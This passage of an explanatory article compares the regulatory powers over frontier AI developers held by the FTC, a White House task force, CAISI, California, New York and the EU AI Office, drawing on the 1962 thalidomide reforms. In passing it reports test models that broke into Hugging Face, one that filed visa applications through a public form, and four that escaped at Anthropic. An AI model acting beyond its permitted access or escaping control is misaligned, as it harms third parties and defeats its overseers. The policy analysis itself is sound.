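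If the FTC finds a violation, it can bring a case before its own administrative judge, who can order the company to stop, or it can ask a federal court for an injunction. Most companies settle and accept an order that typically lasts 20 years. Several privacy settlements require an outside assessment every two years, and a 2021 order required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition algorithms it had built from users' pictures. A settlement with OpenAI could therefore include the independent audits that California dropped from SB 53.

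The FTC's financial powers are weaker. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act. Penalties of a little over $50,000 per violation apply mainly when a company breaks an existing order or a specific FTC rule. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012, then paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC said it had broken that order. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the agency could no longer use its main legal route for recovering customers' money.

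No developer needs the FTC's permission to release a model. The FTC can ask a judge for a preliminary injunction against a company that is about to break the law, so in theory it could delay a release, but it would have to persuade the judge that the release itself was deceptive or unfair. The order would also have to be specific. In 2018 an appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD because the order demanded a "reasonable" security programme without saying what the company had to stop doing. An order to make a model reasonably safe could fail for the same reason, especially while experts disagree about what safeguards are adequate.

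The FTC could instead write rules for the whole industry, but the procedure, which dates from 1975, usually takes years. The agency must hold hearings and have reason to believe that the practice it wants to regulate is widespread.

### A reporting mandate without a statute

The White House has set up a body that somewhat resembles an AI regulator, the Super Intelligence Force. Trump chose Ferguson and three other officials to lead it, and it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. It has no statutory authority or budget, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). The voluntary accord that preceded it is one page long and contains no penalties or deadlines. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did not sign.

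On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies must report security incidents and fix them. The day before, Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. The department processed none of them. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the force called reporting a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement. A week later the force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

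The mandate came one day after the disclosure, so it looks like exposure-driven regulation, but it is not a binding rule because the force has no legal authority to make one. Companies may obey it anyway, because Ferguson, one of the force's leaders, is also running the FTC's investigation into them. That gives the force influence, which could disappear if he left either job or lost interest.

### Five other authorities

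Other agencies and laws also affect frontier developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

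| Body | Can it demand documents? | Can it order changes? | Can it stop a release? | When the power began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | No. Developers share models voluntarily | No | No | It has no compulsory powers |
| California's Attorney General | Yes, by subpoena under general state law | Only through a court | Only through a court, on untested arguments | 1 January 2026 for SB 53. The consumer law powers are decades older |
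| California's Office of Emergency Services | It receives incident reports and risk summaries, but has no clear power to demand more | No clear power | No | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, under the RAISE Act | Developers must file reports. The attorney general can also use older subpoena powers | Mainly indirectly, through penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | No | 1 January 2027 |
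| EU AI Office | Yes, and it can demand access to the model itself | Yes | Yes. It can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 2 August 2026 |

The New York legislature originally passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators removed that ban, which was the part of the law most like drug regulation.

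The EU AI Office has by far the strongest powers. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores the office's demands up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the office's approval before they release a model, and the office can demand safeguards against a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found serious, substantiated grounds for concern. The law also applies mainly to models on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company keeps for internal research, such as the most capable of the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

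### The federal challenge to state laws

The state powers in the table may not last. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so this one directed several federal agencies to work against state AI laws. The Justice Department was to create a task force to sue states. The Commerce Department was to list the state laws it considered onerous and withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them.

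The order also asked the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides a state law that requires an AI model to alter truthful answers. The theory is that such a law forces a company to deceive its customers. This theory hardly applies to SB 53, which does not dictate a model's answers.

Two other arguments are more relevant. The federal government could argue that SB 53 burdens trade between the states, since most of a frontier developer's customers live outside California. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pig housing that mostly affected farmers elsewhere. The stronger argument is probably that forcing a company to publish a safety framework violates its freedom of speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation.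 California could reply that test results and safety procedures are facts about a product, and that courts give states more freedom to make companies disclose such facts.

In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, and Colorado replaced the law the next month. The dispute was about AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, so it settled little about laws on catastrophic risk. No court appears to have struck down SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

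Congress could override the state laws much more reliably than the Justice Department could. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Later bills that would trade pre-emption for federal rules have more support, though. The executive order also directed officials to draft a pre-emption law that would exempt state child safety laws. If Congress followed that plan, California might keep many of its protections for children who use chatbots but lose its rules on catastrophic risk.

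Pre-empting SB 53 would also weaken the FTC, because large developers could then stop publishing safety frameworks or publish vaguer ones, leaving the agency with fewer specific promises to enforce.

### The comparison with drugs in 1962

By July 1962 the FDA already had the power to keep an unproven drug off the market. Merrell had to show that thalidomide was safe, and Frances Kelsey had the training to judge the company's evidence.

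No American body has that combination for frontier AI. The FTC can compel companies to hand over records but has little experience of testing advanced models, while CAISI has the experience but cannot compel anyone. A developer can also release a model without convincing any official that it is safe, and to act against the developer, the FTC or a state must prove that it broke the law. They therefore have standing authority over dishonesty and some harm that has already happened, but not over the release of a dangerous model. The EU comes closer, although its powers were only four months old in early December 2026.

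The old drug law also had a gap. It gave the FDA little control over drugs that companies were still testing, which let Merrell give thalidomide to thousands of American patients as part of its supposed investigation. Congress closed that gap in 1962. Frontier AI has a similar gap today, since the models that attacked Hugging Face and the four that escaped at Anthropic were all still in testing.

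### Whether general consumer law is enough

Supporters of general consumer law can point to its speed. The FTC opened its investigation within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, without waiting for Congress to define a frontier model. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, and Trump has said that existing laws can deal with any harm the companies cause. Meta's $17 billion settlement shows that old consumer laws can force large changes to a product. These laws would also probably survive the pre-emption of AI-specific statutes, depending on the wording.

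This is a fairly good case for injured users because the injuries have already happened, the victims can describe them, and states are suing over what companies told the public. But the process can be slow. In the Meta case, nearly five years passed between the Facebook disclosures and the settlement.

The case for relying on the FTC's powers is much weaker for catastrophic risk. A penalty after a disaster comes too late, and the FTC would struggle to prove beforehand that the injury was likely. Deception law also discourages developers from making firm commitments.

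Enforcement of general law also depends heavily on who is in charge. Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and the chairman now helps lead a White House task force on the same industry. Anthropic fears that the government will treat it too harshly, while a critic of the industry might fear that the government will let a favoured company off. Both fears are reasonable when the same few officials decide whether to bring a case. By contrast, Kelsey could hold up a drug even as a newcomer at the FDA, because her job was to review applications and the law gave the agency a decision to make on each one.

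A dedicated agency would also have problems. Congress took decades to give the FDA authority over tobacco, and the largest manufacturer helped shape the law. A weak AI regulator might approve dangerous models, and the companies could then cite its approval in court.

Congress could avoid some of that delay by giving CAISI the power to require tests and hold back models that fail them. CAISI already has people who understand the models, and the FTC would need years to match their expertise. The FTC and the states could keep pursuing false claims and injuries to users. CAISI's new power would have to cover internal testing as well as release, because a power over release alone would not have addressed any of the escapes that prompted the FTC's inquiry.
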